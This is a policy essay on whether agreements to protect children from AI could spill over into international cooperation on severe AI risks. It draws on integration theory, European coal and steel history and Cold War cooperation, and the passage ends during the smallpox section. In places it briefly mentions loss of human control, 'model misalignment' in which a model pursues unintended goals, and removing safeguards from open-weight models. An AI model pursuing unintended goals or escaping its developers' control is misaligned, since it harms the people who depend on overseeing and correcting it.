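# Whether agreement on child safety can lead to cooperation on severe AI risks

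## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Governments that disagree about how to control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often agree that children need protection from it. Some advocates and researchers expect this agreement to help states cooperate on much larger dangers, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or an AI system that its developers can no longer control. Political scientists call the spread of cooperation from one task to another *spillover*, and have debated it since David Mitrany and, later, Ernst Haas wrote about how states come to work together.

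In autumn 2026, many more governments supported action on child safety than on severe AI risks. In September, 26 states backed a plan from the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence, according to the Élysée (the French president's office) in *Lancement de la feuille de route de la coalition* (2026). In November, nine governments signed a declaration on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Élysée published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

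The two numbers should be compared with caution. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed a broad text in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI in February 2025, so child safety is not the only subject that attracts many signatories. The number of signatories may depend as much on how little a text asks as on its subject. States' willingness to sign also varies from text to text. The United Kingdom signed the Paris Call but not the 2025 text, and China did the reverse. The children's coalition also started from the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which UN News' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) describes as the world's most widely ratified human rights treaty, so its members were largely restating duties they had already accepted.

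### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that agreement on child safety causes cooperation on severe AI risks, which otherwise would not happen, or not for many years. The weak form is that the agreement makes this cooperation quicker, less difficult or somewhat more likely, but the main cause is something else, such as a frightening accident or a change of government.

The strong form is doubtful if states often cooperate on a narrow task for decades without going further, a pattern known as contained cooperation, or if they reach agreements on severe risks without first agreeing on something milder. The weak form is consistent with both findings, but it is very hard to refute because almost any contact between two governments makes the next a little easier. To be worth holding, it has to specify what helped, and the help has to be large enough to matter. The effect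 could also run the other way, with an easy agreement using up the time and political will that a harder one needs.

*Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) comes close to the weak form of the claim. It summarises two discussions among AI governance specialists in February 2026, in which participants urged governments to work together on harms that communities already suffer, without waiting to agree on what "AI safety" means. But the participants wanted that work for its own sake, and some feared that too much attention to frontier risks would hide present harms. The summary comes nearest to explaining how cooperation might carry over in its comparison with cybersecurity, where decades of joint work between institutions produced shared ways of classifying software flaws and a habit of exchanging information. These lasted better than any single set of rules.

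### The two fields compared

Child-safety policy for AI covers several problems. One is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which offenders now generate with AI as well as photograph. The World Economic Forum's *How to design safer digital systems for children* cites a count by the Internet Watch Foundation, which helps to identify and remove such material, showing that photorealistic AI videos of abuse rose by 26,362% in 2025. The increase is clear, but a percentage that large implies a very small starting number. Another problem is companion chatbots, which act as a friend, romantic partner or therapist. The Forum's article warns of emotional dependence and links harmful exchanges with chatbots to crises among teenagers, including some suicides. In a joint statement, 5Rights Foundation (2026) and its allies also criticise systems that exploit children's developmental weaknesses to keep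 them engaged, and companies that train AI on children's data. The remedy governments discuss most often is age checks, by which a service works out whether a user is a child, but these are disputed too.

Severe AI risks are risks of very large harm from advanced AI, through misuse (biological, chemical or cyber attacks) or loss of human control. The Paris Call names both and also mentions "model misalignment", in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

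Harms to children and severe AI risks mostly come from different people. Offenders make CSAM with widely available tools, pupils use "nudification" apps on photographs of classmates, and companies design chatbots that hold a child's attention for too long. A severe attack would probably come from a small number of people with far larger aims, and a developer's own training process could produce loss of control without any attacker. The fields overlap at one point. Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can use it to make abuse images or write malware. The developers who signed the Paris Call acknowledge that removing safeguards is a risk.

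Harm to children is also easier to see. Police and charities can sometimes identify and count the victims of CSAM. Slow effects on mental health or thinking are harder to measure, so the French government wanted a children's charter, which companies signed in November 2026, to fund research. The hardest cases of severe risk lie in the future, and governments have to judge them from test results, near misses and what the Paris Call's signatories term "material precursor signals of serious harm".

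Companies bear most of the direct cost of protecting children, through age checks, redesigned products and lost hours of use. Campaigners want companies to bear it, and a Save the Children press release includes a demand that respect for children's rights become "a condition of doing business". Preventing severe risks would also cost developers money, through testing and delayed releases. But the states that host them might also have slower growth or weaker armed forces, while every country benefits when a developer holds back a dangerous model. Few countries host a frontier developer, so most governments that sign a text on frontier models are asking others to bear the burden.

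Strategic advantage is probably the most important difference between child safety and severe AI risks. A country can keep thirteen-year-olds off companion chatbots without giving anything away to a rival, but it might give something away by slowing its best AI developer. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, addressed both issues within two months. He said "it must be banned" of AI uses that put children at risk, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Macron wants AI ban wherever it threatens children*. At the United Nations in September, he called for independent audits of AI models, but he also said that a race to build frontier models was under way and that France meant to take part, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. At the same session, Donald Trump, the US president, rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and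 said of the technology, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

Outsiders can check many child protection measures. A researcher can open an account as a fourteen-year-old and see how the chatbot responds. Platforms can find known abuse images by hash matching, which compares digital fingerprints without anyone having to share the images. This doesn't work for newly generated images, because their fingerprints aren't on file. Compliance with limits on frontier models is much harder to observe. The Paris Call's signatories promise mechanisms to shut a model down "including during training and internal use", stages that people outside the company cannot see.

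If states agree on child safety because the harm is visible, companies pay and no rival gains, their agreement is poor evidence of what they will do when none of these conditions holds. An advocate of the claim can accept this and reply that the two problems don't need to be alike. A fire brigade and a flood rescue team can share a radio network even though they face different dangers. On this view, the claim depends on whether people who work on severe risks can use what others built to protect children.

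### Four routes for carry-over

Carry-over means taking staff, tools, rules, contacts or trust built in one field and using them in another. Spillover requires carry-over, which could happen in at least four ways, each with a weak point.

Agreement on child safety could lead to cooperation on severe AI risks most concretely through shared institutions and tools. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) called for an international institute for youth AI safety. In November the company signed the children's charter and gave $2 million to the research network under the children's coalition, to develop shared measurement tools. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and negative results will be published. A test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm will not show whether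 a model can help someone culture a pathogen. It looks easier to reuse the contract that gives outsiders access, the rules that protect their independence and the format in which they report. The Paris Call's signatories want several of the same things, including common evaluation methods and standardised publication of findings.

Trust between officials is a second possibility. People who have kept small promises to one another may risk larger ones. This only works if the same people, or at least the same ministries, handle both child safety and severe AI risks. The early signs are fairly good. UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) records that France sent its ambassador for digital affairs and AI to the coalition's launch in Geneva, and that Spain and Kenya sent the ministers responsible for digital policy. These officials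 could plausibly join talks on frontier models. But defence and intelligence agencies would have a large say in any agreement on biological or cyber attacks, and they have little reason to attend a meeting about children.

Legal powers created for child safety may also carry over to severe AI risks. *딥페이크서 아이들 지키자"⋯유엔서 '아동용 AI 출시 전 점검' 논의*, by the Korean journalist 정 (2026), reported that the children's coalition eventually wants AI services promoted as good for children to need approval before release. The coalition also wants developers to open their models to outside researchers. Both are forms of pre-release testing, which means checking a model for dangerous behaviour or abilities before the public can use it. A regulator that can hold back a homework tutor until it passes a test already has inspectors, procedures and perhaps some favourable court rulings. Legislators could extend that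 power to frontier models by changing a definition, which is easier than founding an agency. They could also prevent this, deliberately or not, by limiting the power to products for minors.

Finally, public attention creates coalitions. Parents' groups, charities and legislators who learn to work together on chatbots may go on to demand rules for frontier models, or they may stop working together once they win the law they wanted.

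Carry-over can happen within one country or between states, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A parliament might pass a child-safety law and later let the same regulator inspect frontier models, without any other state promising anything. Officials from two rival states might build a good working relationship on CSAM while neither country changes its domestic law on frontier models. Legal powers and public attention work mainly within a country, while trust between officials works mainly across borders. Domestic carry-over can make international agreement easier, because a government that already inspects its own developers has less to lose from an agreement that requires everyone to do so, but that link needs evidence in each case.

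### Four questions for every case

Advocates and sceptics both cite historical examples. Four questions help to avoid reading too much into examples in which one agreement simply followed another.

1. Did the second cooperation come later? This sounds trivial, but officials often draft agreements years before they sign them, and two processes can run side by side. In Paris in November 2026, governments and companies signed the frontier text one day before the children's summit, and four months after the launch of the children's coalition.
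2. Did it use something built in the first? A good answer names a person, a laboratory, a contract or a clause. General talk of "momentum" does not count.
3. Would it probably have happened anyway? A shared cause, such as a scandal or a new government, can produce both agreements without any link between them. The best available check is usually a similar state that lacked the first cooperation.
4. Did it bind anyone to something costly? A signatory pays a cost when it gives up money, secrecy, a launch date or freedom of action that it would otherwise have kept. The French group CeSIA thinks that the Paris Call lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported. The children's charter is voluntary too, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Macron sitúa la protección de menores ante la IA* (2026).

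Cooperation on child safety carried over if it came first and later cooperation on severe AI risks made use of it. The strong claim also requires that the later cooperation would have been unlikely without the earlier cooperation. The weak claim can still be true if states would have cooperated anyway, but later or at greater expense. If nobody gave anything up, there is little cooperation for either claim to explain.

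### An invented example

Suppose two neighbouring states, Norvia and Estmark, agree in year one to test chatbots before companies sell them to minors. They open a joint laboratory, write a contract under which developers hand over unreleased products, and set up a secure line for incident reports. In year four they sign another agreement. The laboratory will now test whether frontier models can help people make pathogens, and it will have the power to delay a release for up to ninety days.

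The events happened in the right order, since the first draft of the pathogen agreement dates from year three, well after the laboratory opened. Lawyers reused the earlier access contract almost word for word, and the incident line stayed the same. But biologists had to write new tests, and only eight of the laboratory's thirty staff had the security clearance to run them.

Norvia and Estmark might have signed their pathogen agreement even without a child-safety agreement, which would count against the strong claim. In year three, a criminal group nearly released a toxin it had made with a model's help, alarming every government in the region. A third state, Lorran, had no child-safety agreement, yet it signed a similar pathogen agreement with another neighbour that same year. The near-release therefore looks like the main cause. But Lorran's officials needed fourteen months to negotiate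 access with developers, while Norvia and Estmark needed three. This supports the weak claim and suggests that the child-safety agreement saved eleven months. However, one comparison is limited evidence, and Lorran's developers may have been more stubborn for unrelated reasons.

Norvia did not withdraw from the agreement even when it put a Norvian company at a disadvantage. In year five, the laboratory held back the company's model for sixty days while a foreign competitor launched.

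The verdict would change if one fact were different. If Lorran had tried for an agreement after the attack and failed because developers refused to open their models to a laboratory they did not know, the strong claim would have real support. If Norvia and Estmark had only promised to "consider" delaying a dangerous release, the reused contract would still be carry-over, but into an agreement that required nobody to give anything up.

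## The theory of spillover and its test in western Europe, 1943 to 1992

The example of Norvia and Estmark is easy to judge because nobody disputes the facts. The longest real record comes from western Europe, where political scientists developed the idea of spillover and then argued for decades over whether it had happened. Six states put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority in 1951, and by 1992 a community of twelve had agreed on a plan for a common currency. The dispute is over how much the coal and steel agreement contributed to the later cooperation.

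### Mitrany's argument from practical needs

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar who worked in Britain, published *A Working Peace System* in 1943, when the League of Nations had failed and many people wanted to replace it with a federation, either of Europe or of the whole world. Mitrany thought that governments would never sign away their sovereignty all at once, and that a European federation would behave like any other large state. He proposed starting with practical needs that crossed borders. For each one, states would found an agency that had only the powers its task required and included whichever members had a stake in it. Railways would need a continental body, shipping an intercontinental one, and aviation and broadcasting a body open to every country.

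One of Mitrany's models was the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government founded in 1933 to control floods and generate electricity in a river basin that spans seven states. American states had defended their rights against Washington for generations, but the authority worked across all seven without a constitutional amendment. Mitrany expected international agencies to get around sovereignty in the same way. Each would take over a small part of what governments used to do alone, and borders would matter less without being moved. The agencies would coordinate where their work overlapped, and citizens would come to depend on services that a war would cut off.

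This theory, functionalism, does little to explain why governments would go on to the next task. Mitrany relied mostly on need as the explanation, and by his own logic an agency should not act beyond its task. A body that tests chatbots for child safety would have only the powers required for that, which would make it easy to join but give it no authority over frontier models.

### Haas and the three kinds of spillover

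Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, looked to people's interests for the missing driving force. Haas (1958), in *The Uniting of Europe*, studied the European Coal and Steel Community and defined integration as a process in which political actors shift their "loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre". Mitrany had hoped that experts would keep politics out of technical work, but Haas expected politics to drive the work forward as companies, unions, parties and the officials of the new institutions each pursued their own advantage. His version became known as neofunctionalism. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, add that Haas, unlike Mitrany, confined his theory to regions and cared more about the attitudes of elites than about popular support. Each has revised the theory and still defends it, but they are frank about its failures.

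Neofunctionalists ended up with three explanations of how cooperation spreads, although the names for them came later than Haas's book.

*Functional spillover* happens when states cannot do one task properly without taking on another. Coal and steel are heavy, so freight adds a good deal to their price. If governments abolish tariffs on steel but a national railway charges more to carry foreign steel than domestic steel, foreign steel is still at a disadvantage. To get the common market they wanted from the first agreement, the governments have to agree about railways too. Haas thought that modern economies had so many of these connections that integration in one sector would create pressure for it in the next, and eventually in the whole economy.

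*Political spillover* happens when people redirect their demands to a new authority. Once an authority in Luxembourg makes decisions about steel prices, steel companies and unions have a reason to form European associations and lobby there. If they gain from the arrangement, they press their own governments for more of it. Leon Lindberg, the other leading neofunctionalist, thought something similar happened to civil servants. Thousands of national officials met in working groups, grew used to looking for joint solutions, and became less inclined to veto. Lindberg was more cautious than Haas. He thought people would shift their expectations to the new centre, but not necessarily their loyalties.

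*Cultivated spillover* comes from the central body itself. Its staff want their institution to grow. Because they draft the proposals and know what every government wants, they can assemble a package in which each government concedes something in one field and gains something in another. They can also court interest groups and national officials, who then argue for the institution at home.

The three would reinforce one another. For example, steel companies annoyed by unfair freight rates would complain to the central body, and its staff would propose a common transport policy. Haas at first considered the process more or less automatic. He predicted that a political community would form in Europe within the twelve-year transition set by the 1957 Treaty of Rome, but neofunctionalists dropped this forecast within a few years.

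### From coal and steel to a common market

Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed the Coal and Steel Community in 1950, following a plan by the French official Jean Monnet. West Germany's neighbours feared that it would dominate the steel industry again and leave them short of what they needed to rebuild. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty. The Community's executive, the High Authority, could fine companies, help finance their investments, or forbid those investments. If national ministers agreed there was a "manifest crisis", it could also set production quotas. In 1957 the same six states founded the European Economic Community, with a common market for most goods, and Euratom, for civil nuclear energy.

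Haas saw the expansion he had expected. The High Authority had some influence, members were buying more of one another's steel, and companies and unions had begun to organise across borders. The order of events and the membership both fit his theory.

Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, looked at what the six governments did and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. When the common market for coal opened in 1953, governments abolished tariffs and quotas that were not in force anyway, and they went on protecting their own industries. France controlled domestic steel prices in breach of the treaty, West Germany helped its producers through tax credits, and Italy kept its special exceptions past their expiry. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that companies broke its pricing rules more often than they obeyed them, and responded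 by letting them depart from their published prices by up to 2.5%. Haas thought this showed flexibility, but the economist William Diebold thought it showed that the High Authority could not enforce its rules. French and Italian steel producers then challenged the concession before the Community's court, which struck it down.

Transport is the most awkward case for Haas because it was the textbook example of functional spillover. Discriminatory railway rates continued to distort the steel market, as the theory predicted, but the governments rejected a proposal for a transport community and lived with the distortion. They could tolerate this because the shortage they had feared never came. Cheap American coal reached Europe, and no government much wanted its steelworks to face real competition. When a glut of coal caused a crisis in 1959, the High Authority asked for emergency powers, and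 France, West Germany and Italy refused.

The six governments also gave the Economic Community's new Commission weaker enforcement powers than the High Authority had. The High Authority could fine companies and withhold payments, while the Commission could only take a government to court, where the most it could win was a declaration that the government had failed to meet an obligation. If success in coal and steel had persuaded the six to go further, one would expect them to have given the Commission at least as much power.

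Some things did carry over. Alter and Steinberg report that negotiators used the coal and steel treaty as the template for the Economic Community and copied its procedure for preliminary rulings, by which a national judge asks the European court what European law means. That procedure later became one of the main ways in which European law gained force inside member states. This is carry-over in the strict sense, because the copied clause can be identified. Governments had also learned from coal and steel that their ministers could restrain a supranational executive, which may have made them less nervous about founding another. A child-safety body for AI could reassure governments in the same way if they found they could restrain it, but they would probably want to be able to restrain the next body too.

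It is harder to say whether the Economic Community would have existed without the coal and steel treaty. The Dutch government had been pressing for a general customs union since the early 1950s, partly because it disliked integrating one sector at a time. The earlier treaty probably saved the negotiators time and gave them a design they trusted, which is the kind of help the weak form of the claim predicts.

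### A rejected army and an empty chair

The same six governments tried almost at once to extend their cooperation from steel to defence. In 1952 they signed a treaty for a European Defence Community, which would have put West German troops into a common European army. In August 1954 the French parliament refused to ratify it, which also ended plans for a political community. West Germany rearmed anyway and in 1955 joined the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), whose members kept control of their own armies.

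The Japanese political scientist Kamo Takehiko, quoted in *E.B・ハースの統合論*, concluded that the politics of welfare could not easily replace the politics of defence, and that states could hardly cross the gap between them. He may be right, but the Defence Community doesn't test this claim well. The High Authority had been working for only two years when the treaty failed, and neofunctionalists expected loyalties to shift slowly. The plan also came from alarm over the Korean War rather than from requests by steel companies or Luxembourg officials. The episode does count against the hope that goodwill from a technical agreement will quickly help governments with a military one.

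The second setback came from inside the Economic Community. France badly wanted to settle the financing of farm policy. In spring 1965 the Commission proposed to do so in a package that would also give the Community its own revenue and its parliament more say over the budget. This was cultivated spillover as the theory describes it. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, saw what the Commission was doing and withdrew French ministers from Council meetings for about seven months, in what became known as the "empty chair" crisis. France returned in January 1966 on terms that, in practice, let a government block a majority vote by declaring that a very important interest was at stake.

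De Gaulle wanted to keep the common market, from which French farmers gained a great deal, but stop the Commission from using its benefits as leverage. In the 1968 edition of his book, Haas conceded that he had left out the "dramatic political actor", a leader who cares about more than economic gain.

### High and low politics

Stanley Hoffmann, a Harvard political scientist, based a general objection to the theory on these setbacks. Hoffmann (1966), in *Obstinate or Obsolete*, separated welfare, where integration could work, from what he called "high politics", meaning foreign policy, defence and a nation's place in the world. Scholars usually call the welfare side "low politics".

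The distinction rests on how governments treat uncertainty. In trade or farming, a government can accept a vague bargain because a gain on one item will probably make up for a loss on another. On a vital matter, Hoffmann argued, nothing makes up for a loss, so governments prefer to rely on themselves, even if that is also risky. Monnet's followers hoped to consume sovereignty leaf by leaf, like an artichoke. Hoffmann replied that "even an artichoke has a heart", and that governments grow more watchful as they give up more sovereignty. On this view, progress in low politics can make high politics harder, because it brings states sooner to the questions they disagree on.

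Two of his other points bear on AI. The first is that quarrels over high politics can spread to low politics. A dispute over who may build the strongest models could lead a government to refuse foreign inspectors access to those models, even if they only wanted to check how the models respond to children. The second is that small states gain the most from functional cooperation, since welfare makes up more of their politics, while large powers find it less satisfying. For severe AI risks, however, the consent of the few states with frontier developers matters most.

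Hoffmann gave no firm test for what counts as high politics, which weakens his argument. Control of borders and of the currency looked much like high politics in 1966, yet by 1992 member states had agreed to share a good part of both. A defender can always say afterwards that these were never high politics. But armies and the decision to use them remained national. Biological weapons and military uses of AI seem to belong in the same category as armies. A rule on testing commercial models is harder to classify, and governments may disagree about where it belongs.

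### Schmitter's alternatives and Haas's retraction

Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas, accepted that spillover was only one possible outcome. In *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration* (1970), he asked how states come to share authority over decisions with an international organisation. He and others worked out a range of responses to a crisis. Stumpf, in *The further development of Neofunctionalism*, arranges these responses by scope (how many subjects the organisation covers) and level (how much authority it has). The examples in the table are invented and concern an international body that inspects chatbots for minors.

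| Response | Scope | Level | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Up | Up | The body also inspects frontier models and can delay their release |
| Build-up | Same | Up | It can now block unsafe chatbots, but only those for minors |
| Spill-around | Up | Same | Governments found a separate forum on frontier models and keep control of it |
| Retrench | Down | Up | It gives up age checks and makes binding decisions on chatbots |
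| Muddle-about | Up | Down | It debates every AI risk and loses its right to inspect |
| Spill-back | Down | Down | Members withdraw their commitments and only exchange information |
| Encapsulation | About the same | About the same | It updates its tests and carries on |

According to Stumpf, Schmitter thought the most likely response was encapsulation, his term for contained cooperation. If he was right, an agreement on child safety would normally stay limited to child safety, and anyone who predicts more has to explain why this case is different. Spill-around produces a second agreement soon after the first, so it can be mistaken for spillover even if the new forum has no staff, powers or rules from the old body.

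The slump of the 1970s further weakened the case for neofunctionalism. Critics observed that Haas had assumed steady growth, and that governments short of money put their own interests first. But outside shocks could also lead states to cooperate. European monetary cooperation began to develop after US President Richard Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971.

In 1975 Haas published a monograph called *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*. In *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration*, Haas (1976) named three of the theorists' assumptions that no longer held: that integration would end in a recognisable set of institutions, that a government torn between its regional partners and outsiders would side with its partners, and that governments made decisions in small steps without an overall plan. Since 1968, he wrote, most governments in the European Communities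 had stopped behaving like this. They had realised that many problems were connected, and had begun trying to deal with several at once.

The retraction was narrower than its title suggests. Haas still thought his theory described how governments had behaved in the 1950s and early 1960s. But his later view undercuts a central hope behind the theory. Spillover works best when officials make one decision after another without seeing where they lead, and officials who see the connections can decide in advance how far to go.

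### The revival and Moravcsik's explanation

In 1986 the member states signed the Single European Act, which committed them to remove the remaining barriers to trade by the end of 1992 and replaced national vetoes with majority voting on most of the laws this required. Neofunctionalism became popular again. Its supporters could point to the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of company heads who lobbied hard for a single market because one set of rules would cost them less than twelve. They could also point to the Commission, which had drawn up a programme of some 300 measures and persuaded governments and business to support it.

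Andrew Moravcsik, an American political scientist, offered a rival explanation in a 1991 article on how governments negotiated the Act. He argued that the decisive change took place within national governments. In 1983 France's Socialist government gave up trying to expand its economy alone, and after that the governments of France, West Germany and Britain all wanted freer markets. They struck a bargain close to what the least willing of them would accept. Britain agreed to more majority voting than it liked, partly because France and West Germany hinted that they might go ahead without Britain. Moravcsik thought that business groups had mobilised too late to start the process, and that the Commission had helped to shape a deal that governments already wanted.

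The two accounts disagree more about causes than events, and evidence from the steel industry favours Moravcsik. In 1981, after years of expensive national rescues, governments declared a manifest crisis in steel and let the Commission set compulsory quotas. For the first time, the Coal and Steel Community worked roughly as Monnet had hoped. Observers expected steelmakers and governments to want more intervention of this kind. But when recession returned in the early 1990s and companies in several countries asked the Commission to step in again, governments refused because most of them now believed in free markets. Alter and Steinberg conclude that people supported or opposed particular policies, and that nobody had become attached to integration itself. Governments let the treaty expire in 2002, and few people noticed.

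What followed the single market supports neofunctionalists better. If people could cross internal borders without checks, each country would depend on its neighbours to control the outer border, so governments took up common rules on visas, asylum and police cooperation. Niemann and Schmitter treat this dependence as strong functional pressure. They add that officials believed in the link between open internal borders and common rules more firmly than the facts warranted, since Europe's borders had always been porous, but the belief was enough to make them act. As in Moravcsik's account, governments signed the agreements, but they were responding to a problem that their previous agreement had created, and his account explains less about where such problems come from.

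### The conditions for spillover

Haas and later writers attached so many conditions to spillover that the theory became hard to refute, as Moravcsik complained. Four conditions come up repeatedly: linked tasks, organised interests, a central body with powers, and similar political systems. A child-safety agreement on AI could meet some of these more easily than others.

Lindberg held that spillover needs a task that cannot be completed on its own. Later writers added that officials have to find the link convincing. The political scientist Paul Pierson pointed out that the number of possible links rises faster than the number of subjects. Four subjects make six pairs, and eight make 28. But a possible link may not be real, and child safety is not strongly linked to severe AI risks, since inspectors can finish their tests for one without starting on the other. The best candidate for a real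 link is the general-purpose models that many products children use run on. An inspector may need to see how the developer's safeguards work and how easily someone can remove them. That could justify giving inspectors wider access to developers, but probably not the power to delay frontier models.

Governments can also anticipate spillover. In 1996 and 1997 they discussed whether to extend the Commission's powers over trade to cover services. Several saw the advantages but refused because they feared that the Commission would use the change to open their domestic markets. A government that hears advocates describe child safety as the first step towards controls on frontier models may react similarly, by staying out of an agreement or by writing limits on its scope into the text.

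Of the conditions for spillover, child safety best meets the need for organised interests. Charities and parents' groups already work across borders, and the benefits they seek are easy to see. But Haas expected groups to ask for further integration because they would gain more from it, and a children's charity gains nothing in particular from tests for biological risk. Developers might gain from a shared testing system. Whatever the tests cover, a company that sells the same model in fifty countries has much the same reason to want a single system as European industrialists had to want a single market. OpenAI's call for an international institute on youth safety fits that pattern, although it doesn't show that the company would accept binding tests of its frontier models. Civil servants could also develop shared habits, but Niemann and Schmitter warn that this takes time and tends to fail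 when members distrust one another or the subject becomes politically heated.

Child safety for AI has no central body with powers yet, only a research network and a voluntary charter. The High Authority's history suggests that formal powers alone would not be enough. The Commission did best when a powerful member state and interest groups supported it and it knew when to stop, but in 1965 it pushed too far. Alter and Steinberg think that governments gave the Commission exceptional powers over steel in 1981 partly because the treaty that allowed them was due to expire, so the powers could not become permanent. Governments might likewise give a child-safety inspectorate with a fixed end date powers that they would refuse a permanent one.

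In *International Integration* (1961), Haas asked whether methods from Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels could succeed in Accra, Bangkok and Cairo, or at the United Nations. Niemann and Schmitter answer that the theory presumes developed, diversified economies and democratic governments. Political spillover needs democracy because it depends on companies, unions and charities that are free to organise and put pressure on their rulers. A child-safety agreement among European democracies would meet this condition, but one that depended on both the United States and China would not. The United States and the Soviet Union did not meet it either, but they cooperated on technical tasks for more than thirty years.

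## Technical cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, 1955 to 1991

The six states that shared their coal and steel were friends or trying to become friends. The countries that matter most for severe AI risks are rivals, so the Cold War is a closer comparison. In 1955 American and Soviet scientists attended a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Over the next 36 years the two countries worked together on nuclear inspections, a vaccination campaign, a space flight and rules for warships, while each kept missiles aimed at the other. If technical cooperation can spread into high politics, we should see some sign of it in this period.

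### The atomic agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks like a strong example of spillover. Governments founded it in 1957 to promote the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. It later took on inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states promised never to acquire nuclear weapons.

The International Atomic Energy Agency was always meant to limit nuclear weapons as well as promote peaceful development. *Looking back*, by David Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's statute and worked there until 1981, describes the plan that US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in December 1953. Eisenhower wanted the agency to take in so much American and Soviet fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, that neither side would have enough left for a surprise knock-out attack. The agency would pass the material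 on to countries that needed electricity and share nuclear knowledge with them. It would also apply safeguards, the inspections and accounts that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) traces the idea of safeguards to a declaration by the American, British and Canadian leaders in November 1945.

By 1957 the disarmament plan had no prospect of working, nuclear material was plentiful, and the Geneva conference had made most of the secrets public. The International Atomic Energy Agency had no inspection system and nothing to inspect. Its board spent week-long sessions arguing about which government should represent China and whether East Germany could join. Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official, thought the Cold War was fiercer in that boardroom than at the UN itself. The staff kept the agency useful by doing work its statute did not mention,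 such as giving technical assistance to developing countries and promoting the use of radioisotopes.

The agency's inspection role grew in steps. Inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway. The American and Soviet positions on safeguards began to converge a year later, and the agency introduced two sets of rules between 1964 and 1971. The statute had envisaged checks on individual plants and supplies of fuel, so a country could have one reactor under inspection and another outside it. The treaty called for safeguards on all the nuclear material in a state that had renounced the bomb. The Acronym Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency* notes that Article III of the treaty is the basis of the agency's responsibility for these safeguards. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons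 programme that the wider system had not detected, and governments strengthened the rules again.

The agency did not cause the treaty, which Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, credits to outside events. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 pushed the superpowers to look for common ground, and France and China acquired nuclear weapons in 1960 and 1964, which made it easy to imagine a dozen more countries doing so. Ireland had proposed a treaty about ten years before governments approved one, when the agency had barely opened. The remaining obstacle was a plan for the United States to share control of nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, including West Germany. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, treats a US–Soviet understanding about this plan, reached between 1964 and 1966 without the agency's involvement, as what opened the way to the treaty.

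By 1968, the International Atomic Energy Agency had inspectors, written procedures and six years of practice, all of which members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could use. Without the agency, the superpowers would probably still have wanted a treaty, but they would have had to create an inspectorate while negotiating it. Euratom had inspectors too, but the Soviet government had little reason to trust a western European body. The case therefore supports the claim that earlier cooperation makes later agreements easier better than the stronger claim that it makes governments want them.

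The treaty also required unequal sacrifices from its members. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and let inspectors in, while the superpowers kept their arsenals. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that both superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, fearing that such challenges could lead to war between them. A treaty on frontier models might appeal to leading AI states for similar reasons, and other states might resent it.

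The IAEA's founders wrote safeguards into its statute in 1956, so later governments were developing a power that the agency already had on paper. By contrast, an AI body set up only for child safety would need a broader mandate to address severe risks. Fischer also observed that countries with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance when things went well and gave it more to do after something went wrong, as they did after the Chernobyl reactor disaster in 1986.

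### Smallpox and the Soviet weapons programme

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate smallpox and offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year. The Soviet Union had just returned to the organisation after a long boycott and wanted to make a notable contribution. The United States was paying for a rival campaign against malaria and showed no enthusiasm for the proposal. The WHO adopted the smallpox programme in 1959 but gave it one medical officer in Geneva and four field staff for most of the developing world, according to the historian Erez Manela in *A Pox on Your Narrative*.

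US President Lyndon Johnson changed course in May 1965, when the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. Eradicating smallpox was a cheap and uncontroversial way to repair that reputation. The United States was also spending $15 million to $20 million a year on protecting its own population from the disease, according to health policy analyst Nellie Bristol in CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*. Both superpowers therefore had selfish reasons to take part, some of which came from their competition with each other.

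The full campaign began in 1967, when smallpox still killed about two million people a year. Over the next decade, 150,000 health workers, most of them local, tracked down outbreaks and vaccinated the people around them. The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses. The United States directly gave $25 million of the $98 million total cost and was the largest contributor to the WHO's budget. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and the WHO certified eradication in 1980.

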